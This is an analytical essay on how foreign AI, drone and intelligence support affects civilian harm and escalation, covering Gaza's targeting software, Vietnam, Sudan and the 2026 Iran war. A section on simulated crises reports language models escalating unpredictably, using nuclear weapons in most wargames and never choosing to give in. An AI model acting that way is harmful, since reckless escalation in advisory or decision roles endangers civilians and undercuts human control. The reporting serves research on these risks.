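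By November 2026 Ukraine had retaken more land than it lost for two months running, according to Colby. Drones with AI guidance had spread widely that year, but American intelligence sharing had also returned to full strength by August and European support had grown, so the gains may not be due to AI alone. Success may also attract help. John Cornyn, a senator on the intelligence committee, saw a link between Ukraine's victories and its improved access to American intelligence: "Everybody loves a winner." If so, Ukraine received more help partly because it was already doing better, and a simple comparison of good and bad months would overstate what the help achieved.

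## Whether AI support makes attacks on civilians more likely

In 2026 Washington and Kyiv quarrelled over refineries and warehouses, but in other wars fought with foreign drones or AI the main worry is civilian deaths. In Sudan, drones killed more than 1,630 civilians in ten months. Some people expect AI from abroad to reduce civilian deaths, because an army that sees better makes fewer mistakes. Others expect it to increase them, because the army can strike faster and needs the local population less. Most of the statistics concern money, weapons and troops rather than AI. The most detailed evidence on AI comes from Gaza, where Israel's army built its own targeting software but relied on American companies for some of its computing.

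### Seeing better and striking faster

A crew whose drone circles over a house for an hour may see children come home, and can wait. Software can check a proposed target against a list of schools and hospitals, estimate from mobile phones how many people are inside, and suggest a smaller bomb. Unlike a state that ships rifles, a supplier that runs the software on its own servers could also see from its records which targets it proposed, how long an officer looked at each one and what the cameras filmed afterwards.

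The opposite argument is that either side may feel freer to abuse civilians if outside support reduces its need for their help. Rebels who live off nearby villages want food, recruits and silence from them, and a government fighting rebels wants civilians to tell it where the rebels are. Foreign money replaces some of this help, and foreign AI can replace some of the informers.

The speed of AI targeting adds to the danger for civilians. Suppose an army has 20 officers who each review proposed targets for eight hours a day, a total of 160 hours. Analysts working by hand propose 100 targets a day, of which 15 per cent are wrong (a taxi mistaken for a commander's car, say). An hour's review catches 80 per cent of the mistakes. Then a foreign company supplies software that proposes 1,000 targets a day, of which only 10 per cent are wrong. If the officers review them all, they have less than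 ten minutes for each, and a review that short might catch only 30 per cent of the mistakes.

| | Strikes a day | Wrong strikes a day | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts by hand, an hour's review | 88 | 3 | 3.4 per cent |
| Software, under ten minutes' review | 970 | 70 | 7.2 per cent |
| Software, but only 160 targets, an hour each | 147 | 3 | 2.2 per cent |

The software is more accurate than the analysts in both cases where the army uses it, but it spares civilians only if the army lets the officers set the pace. Strikes on the right target also kill bystanders, so 970 strikes will probably kill more civilians than 88, even if the officers catch every mistake.

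### The principal–agent problem

A supplier that dislikes attacks on civilians still has to get its recipient to avoid them, which is the principal–agent problem. *The Delegation of War to Rebel Organizations* (Salehyan 2010) divides this problem into adverse selection, when a state cannot tell before the deal whether a rebel group is competent or reliable, and agency slack, when the group later does things the state does not want.

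A small example shows what determines whether a supplier can restrain a group. Suppose that driving out and robbing villagers is worth 10 to the group, but costs it 12 in lost recruits, taxes and tip-offs. It holds back. Then a foreign state pays most of its bills, and the cost of losing the villagers' goodwill falls to 4. Abuse now brings a gain of 6. The support is worth 30 to the group, so the fear of losing it could outweigh that gain, depending on how often the supplier learns of abuses and how often it then acts:

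- The supplier learns of half the abuses and cuts off support in three out of ten of those cases. The expected loss is 30 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 4.5, and the abuse continues.
- Strike records let the supplier learn of nine abuses in ten. The expected loss is 30 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 8.1, and the group holds back.
- The records are just as good, but another supplier would make up two thirds of the lost support. The expected loss is 10 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 2.7, and the abuse continues.
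- The supplier learns of every abuse but acts on only one in ten. The expected loss is 30 × 1 × 0.1 = 3, and again the abuse continues.

So the case for auditing strikes holds only if the supplier objects to the abuse and would act on what it found, and if the recipient could not easily replace that supplier.

### Sponsors and civilian deaths

Idean Salehyan, David Siroky and Reed Wood tested these ideas in *External Rebel Sponsorship and Civilian Abuse* (2014) by combining data on foreign support for rebel groups with Uppsala's counts of one-sided violence against civilians. Rebels with foreign sponsors tended to kill more civilians. These groups did less harm when their sponsors were democracies or had strong human rights lobbies at home, and more harm when they had several sponsors, since no single state could then restrain them.

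A democracy may also choose better-behaved groups to support. In that case the lower death counts would reflect vetting rather than pressure, and a democracy that armed a brutal group would gain little control over it. One-sided violence is also a poor measure of AI's effects because it excludes bystanders killed in attacks on military targets. AI targeting could kill thousands of people this way without changing the count.

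In *Armed intervention and civilian victimization in intrastate conflicts* (2012), Reed Wood, Jason Kathman and Stephen Gent used data from 1989 to 2005 and found that when outsiders intervened for one side, that side used less violence against civilians and its opponent used more. Their abstract, reprinted in The Monkey Cage's *Do Military Interventions Reduce Killings of Civilians in Civil Wars?* (2013), explains that a weakening force turns to terror because it needs more resources just when it is less able to collect them, and because it loses the control that let it deter defectors by milder means.

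The two findings are easier to reconcile because they concern different effects of outside support. Salehyan, Siroky and Wood studied support that frees rebels from living off the population, while Wood, Kathman and Gent studied interventions that change which side is stronger. AI targeting does more to change relative strength, since it doesn't provide a group with food. It would therefore tend to make the recipient less violent toward civilians and its enemy more violent, so total violence against civilians could rise or fall. But AI also reduces the need for informers, which may have been the main reason for an army fighting guerrillas to treat villagers well.

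Foreign help may also reach people the supplier never chose to help. In *Bases, Bullets, and Ballots*, Dube and Naidu (2015) studied American military aid to Colombia, much of which went to the army's bases. They compared how violence changed in municipalities with and without a base as aid rose and fell. To address reverse causality, they used increases in American military aid outside Latin America as an instrumental variable, since violence in a Colombian town can hardly have caused those increases.

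When aid rose, attacks by right-wing paramilitaries increased more in places with bases than elsewhere, while guerrilla attacks did not change. In election years the paramilitaries also killed more people in places with bases, particularly where the vote was close. The aid was not given to the paramilitaries, but many army units worked with them. AI support could reach militias in the same way if an army shared AI-generated target lists with them, and a list is much easier to pass on than a helicopter. The study covers aid in general and attacks of all kinds, so it does not show how many more civilians died because of the aid.

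### A computer's score in Vietnam

Half a century before Lavender, American officers in South Vietnam used an algorithm to help decide what to bomb. In *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (2018), Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubín used the same algorithm to measure the bombing's effects. South Vietnam was a client state of the United States, which supplied the computer, the software and most of the bombs.

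Advisers in the field answered up to 169 questions about each hamlet's security, politics and economy. A mainframe combined the answers into a score between 1 and 5, rounded it to the nearest whole number and printed it as a letter from E, the least secure, to A. Planners saw only the letter. A hamlet scoring 2.49 therefore got a D and one scoring 2.51 got a C, though they were almost equally secure, and the D hamlet was more likely to be bombed. Dell and Querubín reconstructed the unrounded scores from archives and compared hamlets just above and below each rounding threshold. Because these hamlets were otherwise similar, later differences between them are good evidence of the effects of the bombing.

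The bombing backfired. Going from no air strikes to the average number raised the chance that a village had a communist guerrilla squad by 27 percentage points, compared with an average of 38 per cent across all villages, and lowered the chance that the local government collected taxes by 25 points. More guerrillas also meant a worse score the next quarter, which made more bombing likely.

Dell and Querubín also compared villages on either side of a boundary between two military regions. The US Army ran one region and relied on overwhelming firepower, while the Marines ran the other and put more effort into winning villagers over. Villages on the Army's side plausibly had more insurgent attacks and worse attitudes towards the Americans.

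This is the most convincing study of algorithm-guided bombing. It bears on the argument about goodwill because villagers reacted to the bombs whether or not the planners thought they needed the villagers' support. The study did not measure civilian deaths, and because every hamlet had a score, it does not show whether the planners would have done better without the computer. A modern system with recent images would make fewer crude errors than one based on a questionnaire, but it could get into the same feedback loop if it learned from reactions to its own strikes.

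### Gaza

After Hamas killed about 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023, Israel bombed Gaza faster than its analysts could have picked targets by hand. Aviv Kochavi, who had led the army until that January, said that it used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that an AI system, the Gospel, had produced 100 in a day. The Gospel recommends buildings as targets. Another system, Lavender, scored residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, and reportedly marked as many as 37,000 people.

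Officers told +972 and Local Call that a check of several hundred names had found Lavender was right about 90 per cent of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. At 20 seconds each, officers could have approved all 37,000 names in a little over 200 hours. The officers also said that they were allowed to kill 15 or 20 civilians for one junior militant, and that another program alerted them when a man on the list came home to his family.

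The army disputes this account. It says it does not use AI to identify militants or predict who is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-checking intelligence sources, and that analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful. It blames Hamas for fighting from among civilians. The officers were anonymous, but they had served in the units concerned and described the procedure in detail, so their account deserves considerable weight. The disagreement is also partly about wording, since the same software can be described as a database that scores people or a system that identifies militants.

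Airwars, which documents civilian casualties, counted at least 5,139 civilians killed in the first 25 days of the bombing, nearly four times as many as in any month of any other war it had covered since 2014. It is impossible to say how much of this was due to AI, because the army's rules changed at the same time. The *New York Times* reported in December 2024 that from the first day of the war, mid-ranking officers could risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike, far more than in earlier campaigns. The army might have run short of targets within weeks without the software, but even with it, the army would presumably have rejected many of the targets it struck if the old rules had still applied.

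Foreign companies supplied some of the computing. Google and Amazon have sold cloud services to the Israeli government since 2021 under a contract worth $1.2 billion, and Palantir agreed in January 2024 to support the defence ministry's war effort. The Associated Press reported in February 2025 that the army's use of AI from Microsoft and OpenAI had risen by March 2024 to almost 200 times its level before the attack. The army's uses included transcribing and translating intercepted calls. Nobody has shown that Lavender ran on a foreign cloud, and the army could have done much of this work on its own machines, perhaps more slowly.

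Microsoft's experience with the Israeli army is a rare test of whether a supplier can audit its customer. In May 2025 the company said it had found no evidence that the army had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, but that it could not see what customers did on their own servers. That August the *Guardian*, with +972 and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, kept recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers, and that intelligence officers had used them to choose bombing targets. The army denied that Microsoft worked with it on storing or processing data. Microsoft investigated again and withdrew some services in September.

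The second investigation relied on the company's own business records because its privacy rules kept it from reading the customer's files. As a result, the company learned from journalists what the data on its own servers were for. It could write terms that let it read such files, but an army at war would be reluctant to accept them.

### Imported drones in African wars

Drone crews in Ethiopia, Somalia and the Sahel choose most targets by watching video, so their strikes are evidence about the effects of better surveillance rather than AI. The campaign group Drone Wars UK counted at least 943 civilians killed in 50 drone attacks by African governments and the RSF between November 2021 and November 2024. The count covers six countries, including Sudan, but more than half of the deaths were in Ethiopia.

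The total is probably far too low. The UN Human Rights Office found that 18 Ethiopian drone strikes had killed 248 civilians in the Amhara region alone in less than five months of 2023, an average of about 14 per strike.

The weapons usually hit what the crews aimed at. In January 2022 a drone dropped three bombs on a school compound at Dedebit, in Tigray, where displaced families were sheltering, and killed at least 57 civilians. Human Rights Watch identified the remains of a Turkish guided bomb. It also found that three strikes in Burkina Faso in 2023 had killed at least 60 civilians at two crowded markets and a funeral. Even with a sharper picture, a crew can't tell whether a crowd has gathered for a funeral or to plan an attack, because the two look much the same from above.

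Responsibility can be hard to assign even after a thorough investigation. Amnesty International found that Turkish-made bombs dropped by a TB2 drone killed 23 civilians, 14 of them children, on a farm in southern Somalia in March 2024. It asked both the Somali and Turkish governments to investigate, because Turkey gives Somalia's army more than equipment.

Ethiopia also shows how having several suppliers can weaken each one's influence. Four states supplied its drones, and none is known to have objected to the strikes. Any one that did would have lost a customer without grounding the fleet.

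### The supplier's part at El Fasher

The RSF had foreign drone crews when it took El Fasher in October 2025, but it committed most of the massacre on the ground. Its men waited at the trench they had dug around the city and shot or beat people trying to get out. Foreign support mattered more during the eighteen months before that. Human Rights Watch's *From Bogotá to El Fasher* (2026) draws on interviews with more than 65 survivors of the siege, all of whom described intense fire that killed many civilians. Several said the fire was continuous during daylight in the last days.

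Human Rights Watch located ten videos of Spanish-speaking contractors in and around the city, many of them in combat beside the RSF. Mohamed Chande Othman, who chairs the UN fact-finding mission, told the Human Rights Council in September 2026 that former Colombian soldiers had played an "integral role" in the RSF's drone operations, including before and during the takeover (UN Geneva's *HRC63* (2026)). Six people who fled told Human Rights Watch they had seen white fighters in helmets and body armour, who the organisation believes were Colombian. A woman it calls Amal said that Sudanese fighters did the killing while the foreigners stood next to them.

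The contractors apparently worked for Global Security Services Group, an Abu Dhabi company licensed by the government for armed work. Its founder became secretary general of the presidential court. Contractors passed through an Emirati military base on the way to Sudan, and one of them said Emiratis had trained him. The RSF also had three types of equipment that foreign manufacturers had sold to the Emirati armed forces, including Bulgarian mortar shells from a captured convoy. Some of the other equipment may have reached the RSF before the war, when it was still part of the Sudanese state.

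In December 2026 Human Rights Watch reported on interviews with seven Colombian fighters and eleven former RSF officers, according to allAfrica's *Ethiopia* (2026). Contractors described training in drones, artillery and electronic warfare on Emirati bases. The organisation also reported that people who appeared to be Emirati officers used an encrypted messaging service to follow the fighting and give RSF commanders instructions. Some of the RSF officers had defected to Sudan's army and so had a reason to blame the UAE, but the Colombians had less reason to do so. The UAE denies supporting either side and had not replied to the organisation's letter about these findings.

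International courts use two tests to decide whether a state is responsible for the acts of others. The International Court of Justice asks whether the state had effective control over the particular act, while criminal tribunals have asked whether it had overall control of the group. Human Rights Watch thinks it plausible that the UAE had overall control of the security company. That would make the UAE responsible for sending the contractors, but not by itself for everything the RSF did at the trench.

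Individuals, including the company's managers, can also be guilty of aiding a crime if their help had a substantial effect on it and they knew that it would. Knowledge is easier to show here. The RSF's campaign of ethnic killing in El Geneina, another city in Darfur, took place in 2023 and was widely documented before the first Colombians are known to have arrived in 2024, so whoever sent them cannot claim to have unknowingly chosen an abusive client. It is less clear whether a company that supplies only targeting software has a substantial effect on an atrocity. That would probably depend on whether the killers used the software to find their victims.

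El Fasher fits the statistical findings only in part. The RSF was winning, so it did not attack civilians out of the weakness that Wood, Kathman and Gent would predict as the cause. Ethnic hatred explains more. Foreign crews should give a supplier the closest control over each strike, and if the instructions were real, the supplier could also communicate directly with the commanders. The massacre still happened, so either the UAE did not ask for restraint or the RSF ignored the request. There is no public evidence that the UAE asked. Othman judged that foreign help to both armies in Sudan "has not brought greater protection for civilians" (The Africanists' *UN report on Sudan*).

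None of these investigators reported that AI chose targets at El Fasher. The case concerns drones, artillery and hired men.

### What holds a recipient back

An army's rules on the use of force seem to affect civilian deaths more than its technology does. In Afghanistan, American commanders tightened the rules for air strikes in 2008 and 2009. The UN attributed 828 civilian deaths to the Afghan government and its foreign allies in 2008 and 596 in 2009, although more foreign troops were fighting there, with much the same equipment. In 2023, Israel had far better software than in its earlier Gaza campaigns, but it loosened its rules and killed many more civilians.

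A supplier can influence those rules if it cares about civilians, if the recipient has no other supplier, and if it can block further strikes. The CIA met these conditions in Colombia until 2010, because it held the key to the guided bombs. But it did not control the soldiers who were killing civilians to raise their body counts. Similarly, a company that supplies AI targeting may be able to limit what the army does with its software, but it cannot control what the infantry does in a captured town.

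The recipient's need for local people is a weaker restraint, because foreign aid reduces that need. Vietnam suggests that armies can also misjudge how to keep local people's support. Planners there wanted the villagers' support, but they used a scoring system that repeatedly led them to bomb places where the bombing turned people against them.

No published study seems to compare civilian harm with and without AI in otherwise similar operations. Gaza cannot provide the comparison because the army introduced the software and the looser rules at the same time, and the African wars involved little AI. If the army kept Lavender's scores, researchers could in principle repeat what Dell and Querubín did, by comparing the families of men just above the cut-off with those of men just below it. That would show how being on the list affected families, but not how many strikes the army would have carried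 out without a list.

To test whether AI support makes attacks on civilians more likely, an army would have to give the software to some units before others, keep the same rules on civilian risk in all of them, and let outsiders count the civilian deaths. The outsiders would need to measure both deaths per strike and total deaths, because AI could easily lower the first and raise the second.

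## Whether AI support draws the suppliers into the war

Helping a warring party can make the supplier a target. In early December 2026, International Business Times' *Iran Threatens European Countries if They are Used to Launch Strikes* (2026) quoted a senior Iranian army official who threatened to hit "certain European countries from which attacks on Iran originate". The worst outcome would be a direct war between nuclear powers that began by supplying opposite sides. Most evidence on this danger comes from Cold War proxy wars and from the 2026 Iran war, in which Iran reportedly received foreign satellite images and other intelligence. Only a small part of that help is known to have involved AI.

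### How supply can widen a war

An army that keeps losing depots because a foreign supplier gives its enemy their coordinates may decide to attack the supplier. In November 2024, after Ukraine had fired American and British missiles into Russia, President Putin said that Russia was entitled to strike the military facilities of countries that allowed such attacks. Russia has not openly done so. The threat itself carries little risk, but carrying it out against a nuclear-armed alliance could be ruinous.

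The recipient may also strike deeper into enemy territory than its supplier wants, as when Ukraine attacked Russian refineries and Washington complained. A recipient can even gain from a wider war. Suppose it has a 30 per cent chance of winning a prize worth 100 to it, and an 80 per cent chance if its supplier joins the fighting. The supplier's entry is then worth 50 to the recipient. A raid with a one-in-ten chance of provoking the enemy into attacking the supplier, and so bringing the supplier into the war, is worth 5 to the recipient, before counting any damage the raid does. If the supplier would lose 200 in a wider war, its expected loss from the same raid is 20.

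Rival suppliers can also increase their aid in response to each other, even in different wars. Nawaf Obaid, a Saudi security expert, called Moscow's help for Iran "Russian payback with interest" for American help to Ukraine, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran reportedly used Russian satellites to target US bases in Middle East*. In December, International Business Times' *Russia Has Been Aiding Iran During the U.S. War* (2026) reported that Russian experts were working with Iranians on a type of engine used in some intercontinental missiles. That work doesn't involve AI, but it would be a large escalation from sharing the positions of ships.

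AI targeting can leave a supplier too little time to object to a strike. Suppose a recipient's staff take six hours from finding a target to firing at it, and the supplier's officials need two hours to consider an objection. If AI cuts the six hours to twenty minutes, the supplier must either approve whole categories of targets in advance or give up its say. Mistakes also become harder to interpret. When an autonomous drone hits a third country's ship, the supplier will blame the software whether or not the software was at fault, and the third country has to decide quickly whether to believe the supplier.

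### How suppliers limit the risk

Secrecy can help both sides avoid a wider war. In Korea in the early 1950s, Soviet pilots secretly flew fighters from Chinese airfields against American aircraft. American intelligence knew, and the US government also kept quiet. The political scientist Austin Carson argues in *Secret Wars* (2018) that governments hide such clashes from their own publics, who might otherwise demand escalation, and that rivals often cooperate in hiding them. Supplying target coordinates is easier to hide than sending pilots. But such secrecy works only while the enemy also prefers silence, and in 2026 American officials talked to reporters about foreign help for Iran.

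A supplier can also limit the range of what it provides and the targets it can be used against. In 2022 the United States altered the HIMARS launchers it gave Ukraine so that they could not fire long-range missiles. That year Elon Musk refused to activate Starlink for a Ukrainian operation against the Russian fleet in Crimea (Duveiller 2026, *Vers un renseignement spatial accessible à tous*, a study for the French institute Ifri). Software can apply such limits faster than any official, which partly answers the worry about speed. A targeting service can reject coordinates beyond a certain line whether targeting takes twenty minutes or two seconds. The limit is much weaker in a product that runs on the recipient's own machines, because the recipient's programmers may be able to remove it.

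This kind of control makes secrecy less useful. A supplier whose servers log every target cannot plausibly deny knowing what the recipient was doing, and an enemy that learns of the arrangement has more reason to hold the supplier responsible. A supplier that hands over a drone has less control over how it is used, but can more plausibly claim ignorance.

Suppliers may also keep their aid below the level that would win the war. Noel Anderson calls this escalation control. According to Bethany Lacina's review of his book *Wars Without End*, Anderson finds this control even in tactical choices, such as where foreign troops may move, what rules of engagement they follow and which targets they select.

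The evidence for Anderson's theory is narrower than it first seems. The United States and the Soviet Union both sent military aid to the same war in only 11 per cent of Cold War civil wars, yet the fear of escalation in Anderson's case studies always involves those two. Lacina doubts that the argument applies to suppliers without nuclear weapons, and would treat the risk of escalation as varying with the suppliers' strength and their stake in the war. On that view, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates have less reason to hold back in Sudan than the United States and the Soviet Union had in Angola. They may therefore be more likely to clash, though a clash between them would be far less dangerous for the rest of the world.

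### Does the Cold War record still apply?

No Cold War proxy conflict became a direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, take this as the main objection to their own view that small wars could lead to great-power war in an age of advanced AI. Their answer starts from a simple formula:

risk of great-power war = rate of smaller wars × share with great powers on opposite sides × share of those that escalate dangerously × share that leaders fail to calm

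Kempkey and colleagues give no numbers, so the figures in this example are invented. Of 20 smaller wars in a decade, great powers back opposite sides in 4. Half of those 4 produce a dangerous confrontation, and leaders calm 98 per cent of such confrontations. The expected number of great-power wars is then 2 × 0.02 = 0.04 per decade. If cheap AI support led great powers to back opposite sides in 6 wars instead of 4, the figure would rise to 0.06. If leaders instead calmed only 90 per cent of confrontations, it would rise to 0.2. The result therefore depends mostly on how reliably leaders can calm confrontations, and Kempkey and colleagues ask whether AI makes them less reliable.

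The fact that no proxy war became a superpower war is also weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. If there had been 40 proxy wars and each had a 2 per cent chance of escalating in this way, there would still be about a 45 per cent chance that none did. A risk of 7 per cent per war is hard to reconcile with the record, since the chance that none escalated would then be only about 5 per cent.

Kempkey and colleagues argue that the danger was high and that leaders managed it. They cite the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, when American forces went on heightened alert, and 1,152 moderately serious false alarms in American early-warning systems between 1977 and 1984. The false alarms show that nuclear war could have started by accident, but they are weak evidence about proxy wars. Korea is a better example, and arguably a more serious one than the paper suggests. American and Chinese troops fought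 each other there for more than two and a half years, so the record of no direct war holds only for the two superpowers.

They name four things that contained the danger, and AI would affect each differently:

- Washington and Moscow had built up channels of communication through decades of crises. Convincing AI fakes could make leaders doubt what they see and hear in a crisis, although better early warning might reassure them.
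- Leaders had hours to decide. Automated targeting and defence could leave them much less.
- Superpowers did not fully control their proxies, so each could treat an attack by the other's proxy as the proxy's own doing. That gets harder if the supplier runs the targeting.
- Both recognised the other's nuclear red lines. AI gives leaders no obvious reason to forget them, but a recipient's targeting software may not contain them.

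Kempkey and colleagues warn that autonomous systems erode deniability, but later say that AI makes involvement cheaper and more deniable. Both could be true of different kinds of support, since a secret feed of coordinates is easier to deny than a service that a supplier's engineers run. Kempkey and colleagues think proxy escalation is "somewhat likely" to raise the chance of great-power war, but that the increase may be small. They are more confident of the direction of the effect than of its size.

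Their second formula multiplies the ordinary risk of a great-power crisis by a factor for the effect of smaller wars, where 1 means no effect. It suits the case of Russia helping Iran in retaliation for American help to Ukraine, because that kind of escalation builds up across wars and would not appear in a study of either war alone.

### Language models in simulated crises

Experiments in which language models play governments have led some people to worry that AI could escalate conflicts. In the best known, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models each run eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Each day the countries chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, often by building up arms, and in rare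 cases they used nuclear weapons.

Later tests found large differences between models. A 2025 benchmark from the American think tank CSIS tested seven models on several hundred foreign-policy scenarios. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a small Llama model recommended more escalation than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in about 95 per cent of them, and no model ever chose to give in. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games with no set end but much more aggressive when it faced a deadline.

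These results are only weakly relevant to foreign AI support. The software that suppliers provide mostly finds vehicles in pictures, merges reports or steers drones, while the models in the games decide national policy. The games also set two rivals against each other, with no supplier trying to restrain a recipient. A model faces no consequences for using a nuclear weapon in a game, and its behaviour can change with the wording of the scenario. Maven already ranks courses of action, and the tests would matter more if armies let language models propose them. A useful experiment would give a model the job of a recipient's staff officer, tell it the supplier's limits on range and targets, and compare how often it proposed breaking them with how often human officers did under the same pressure.

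### The Iran war in December 2026

The war began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Fighting paused in April. On 14 June Pakistan's prime minister announced an agreement to end military operations on all fronts, but the ceasefire broke down two weeks later, after Washington blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships, according to the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*. In July Trump agreed to continue talks but declared the ceasefire over (CNA, *Trump says US agreed to Iran's request to continue talks*, 2026).

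The June memorandum did not end the war, which has lasted more than nine months. On 7 December ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) described stalled talks and continuing strikes, though well below the intensity of the first weeks. American warships are blockading Iran's ports and had redirected at least 163 vessels by 4 December. Iran insists on seven conditions for reopening the Strait of Hormuz, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*, and in the space of one week American forces destroyed two sea drones that they say were laying mines there.

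The war has already spread to states that host American forces. Since February, Iranian strikes have damaged at least 20 American military sites in Qatar, Bahrain, the UAE, Jordan, Kuwait, Iraq and Saudi Arabia. Letting a warring party use one's territory is a form of external support, and Iran has treated it as a reason to attack.

### What guided Iran's strikes

MizarVision, a company founded in Hangzhou in 2021, combines satellite pictures with flight and shipping data, and its AI marks and counts the aircraft, fuel stores and missile batteries it finds. On 27 February, the day before the war, it published pictures of dozens of American aircraft at Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia. Less than 48 hours later, Duveiller writes, Iran fired at the base and fatally wounded an American soldier. Iran would have known without the pictures that a large American air base was worth attacking,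 so the timing suggests but does not show that it used them. In a spring report carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima, the *Wall Street Journal* could not determine whether or how Iran was using Chinese images.

The *Financial Times* had stronger evidence about a Chinese-built satellite, TEE-01B. It reported in April that the aerospace force of Iran's Revolutionary Guards had bought the satellite in late 2024 for 250 million yuan, about $37 million. The satellite can pick out details about half a metre across, compared with several metres for the Guards' own satellites. The Irish Times' *Iran used Chinese spy satellite to target US bases* (2026) cites logs showing that it photographed Prince Sultan Air Base on 13, 14 and 15 March. Trump confirmed on 14 March that American planes there had been hit. Five refuelling aircraft were damaged. A picture from the day before would help Iran aim,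 and one from the day after would show the damage.

China's foreign ministry denied the report and accused unnamed forces of fabricating rumours, according to SOFX's *Iran used Chinese spy satellite to target U.S. bases, report says*. Emposat, the Chinese company whose ground stations reportedly served the satellite, said it knew of no Iranian use.

In September CNN reported that Russian satellites had flown over American bases just before Iran attacked them. One of those attacks, on 27 March, wounded 12 American soldiers and destroyed an AWACS radar aircraft at Prince Sultan. Satellite tracks are weak evidence on their own, because if some Russian satellite passed over a base on four days out of five, four out of five strikes would follow a pass by chance. CNN also cited two American officials, which is stronger evidence, and the *Washington Post* had reported early in the war that Russia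 was giving Iran targeting information.

On 17 July Iranian missiles hit a housing area at Muwaffaq Salti Air Base in Jordan and killed three American soldiers. American officials told the *Wall Street Journal* that Iran had obtained high-resolution images of the base from Chinese sources before and after the attack, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Chinese sources gave satelite imagery to Iran for strikes on US bases*. The officials did not name the companies or accuse the Chinese government of direct involvement.

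Iran had other ways to find buildings. Vandermeersch (2026), in *How Online Maps Lay Bare the US Military Bases Targeted by Iran*, an investigation for the research group Bellingcat, found that Google Maps labelled facilities at four of the bases, including Muwaffaq Salti. At Camp Buehring in Kuwait, the labels marked the headquarters and a gym that Iran later destroyed, and a photograph published by the American military confirmed which building was the headquarters. An old map may be enough to hit a building, but a planner needs a recent picture to know which aircraft are parked where. The strikes on the refuelling planes and the AWACS are therefore better evidence of outside help than the strike that killed the three soldiers.

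| Outside source | Link to Iranian strikes | Still unknown | Known use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| MizarVision's published pictures | Prince Sultan shown less than 48 hours before an attack | Whether Iranian planners used them | Marks and counts aircraft and equipment |
| TEE-01B satellite | Logged pictures the day before and after the March strike on refuelling planes | Whether the first picture set the aim points | None reported |
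| Chinese-sourced images of Muwaffaq Salti | American officials say Iran had them before the July strike | Which company supplied them, and whether Iran needed them | None reported |
| Russian satellites | Passes before strikes, and officials' statements | Which pictures Moscow passed on | None reported |

Together, the reports make it likely that outside images helped Iran hit some aircraft, but none shows that AI was the deciding factor. Early American strikes had damaged Iran's radars and satellite systems. Officials thought Iran's aim improved over the summer, but it may also have repaired equipment or learned from its misses. Some experts credit more precise missile guidance that uses BeiDou, China's satellite navigation system.

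### How Washington responded

The United States responded with economic pressure and precautions. Trump warned that China would face "big problems" if it gave Iran air defences, according to L'Orient Today's *Iran used Chinese spy satellite to target US bases, FT reports*, and threatened 50 per cent tariffs on countries that armed Iran. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said of adversaries' intelligence sharing that "ultimately we move things around". On 8 May the State Department imposed sanctions on three Chinese companies and said that targeting American personnel would "not go unanswered" (JNS's *Trump admin sanctions three Chinese firms providing satellite imagery of US assets*).

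The following week Trump flew to Beijing. Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026) notes that Washington wanted China, the largest buyer of Iranian oil, to press Tehran. That may explain why the administration later played the matter down. After the July deaths, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that Beijing's actions had not changed the course of the conflict. In September, shortly before another planned meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, a White House official said that no outside help had improved Iran's ability to hit American targets. That claim is hard to reconcile with the sanctions.

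Iran attacked the states that hosted American forces, while the United States imposed sanctions on companies. One explanation for the difference is that an air base is visible, unlike a data feed. Another is that Kuwait cannot retaliate the way China can. Duveiller's study similarly notes that attacking TEE-01B's control centre in Beijing would be politically far harder than attacking a site in Iran. We can't tell from this war which explanation is right, because the visible supporters were also the weaker ones.

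The Cold War restraints seem to have held here. American officials raised their findings directly with Chinese counterparts, who demanded evidence and rejected the allegations. The response took weeks, so nobody had to decide at machine speed. China also has its own reasons for caution, because it is the largest trading partner of the Gulf states, which Iran is bombing. But the war has not tested these restraints against what Kempkey and colleagues fear most, a proxy's autonomous weapon attacking a great power's forces by mistake.

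### Supplier or bystander

US sanctions covered three kinds of conduct. The State Department's *Fact Sheet* says that Earth Eye, the declared owner of the satellite TEE-01B, provided images to Iran, while MizarVision published open-source images. Chang Guang, which made the satellite, collected images to support Iranian requests, according to an editorial by VOA, a US government broadcaster. Filling a request is good evidence of intent to help, unlike publishing an image for everyone.

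MizarVision's defenders say that it only uses pictures anyone can buy. *Does a Chinese company disclose U.S. military information?*, published by the Chinese news site Newsgd, points out that Western news organisations also publish satellite images of wars. This defence has some merit. In September CBS News published pictures of damaged American bases that serving soldiers had sent it, and an Iranian officer could have used them to check which missiles had hit.

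The House Select Committee on China's *Airbus Space Likely Provided Satellite Imagery of U.S. Military Assets to China* (2026) argues that precise, annotated pictures published in near real time are "targeting data for enemy forces". AI strengthens this argument because an army that finds a raw satellite picture online needs trained analysts to read it, and AI can do much of their work by identifying and counting the aircraft before the picture is published. The publisher may therefore help an army without ever having had contact with it.

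Even the origin of the pictures is disputed. The committee calculated when four Airbus satellites could have photographed one base and concluded that they were the most plausible source, but this shows only that they could have taken the pictures. Airbus says the committee's letter contains many inaccuracies. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces*, the American company Planet Labs says it checked and the pictures were not its own. Another American company, Vantor, says it sells nothing to Chinese entities. If Western images did reach MizarVision through resellers, Western companies unintentionally helped Iran.

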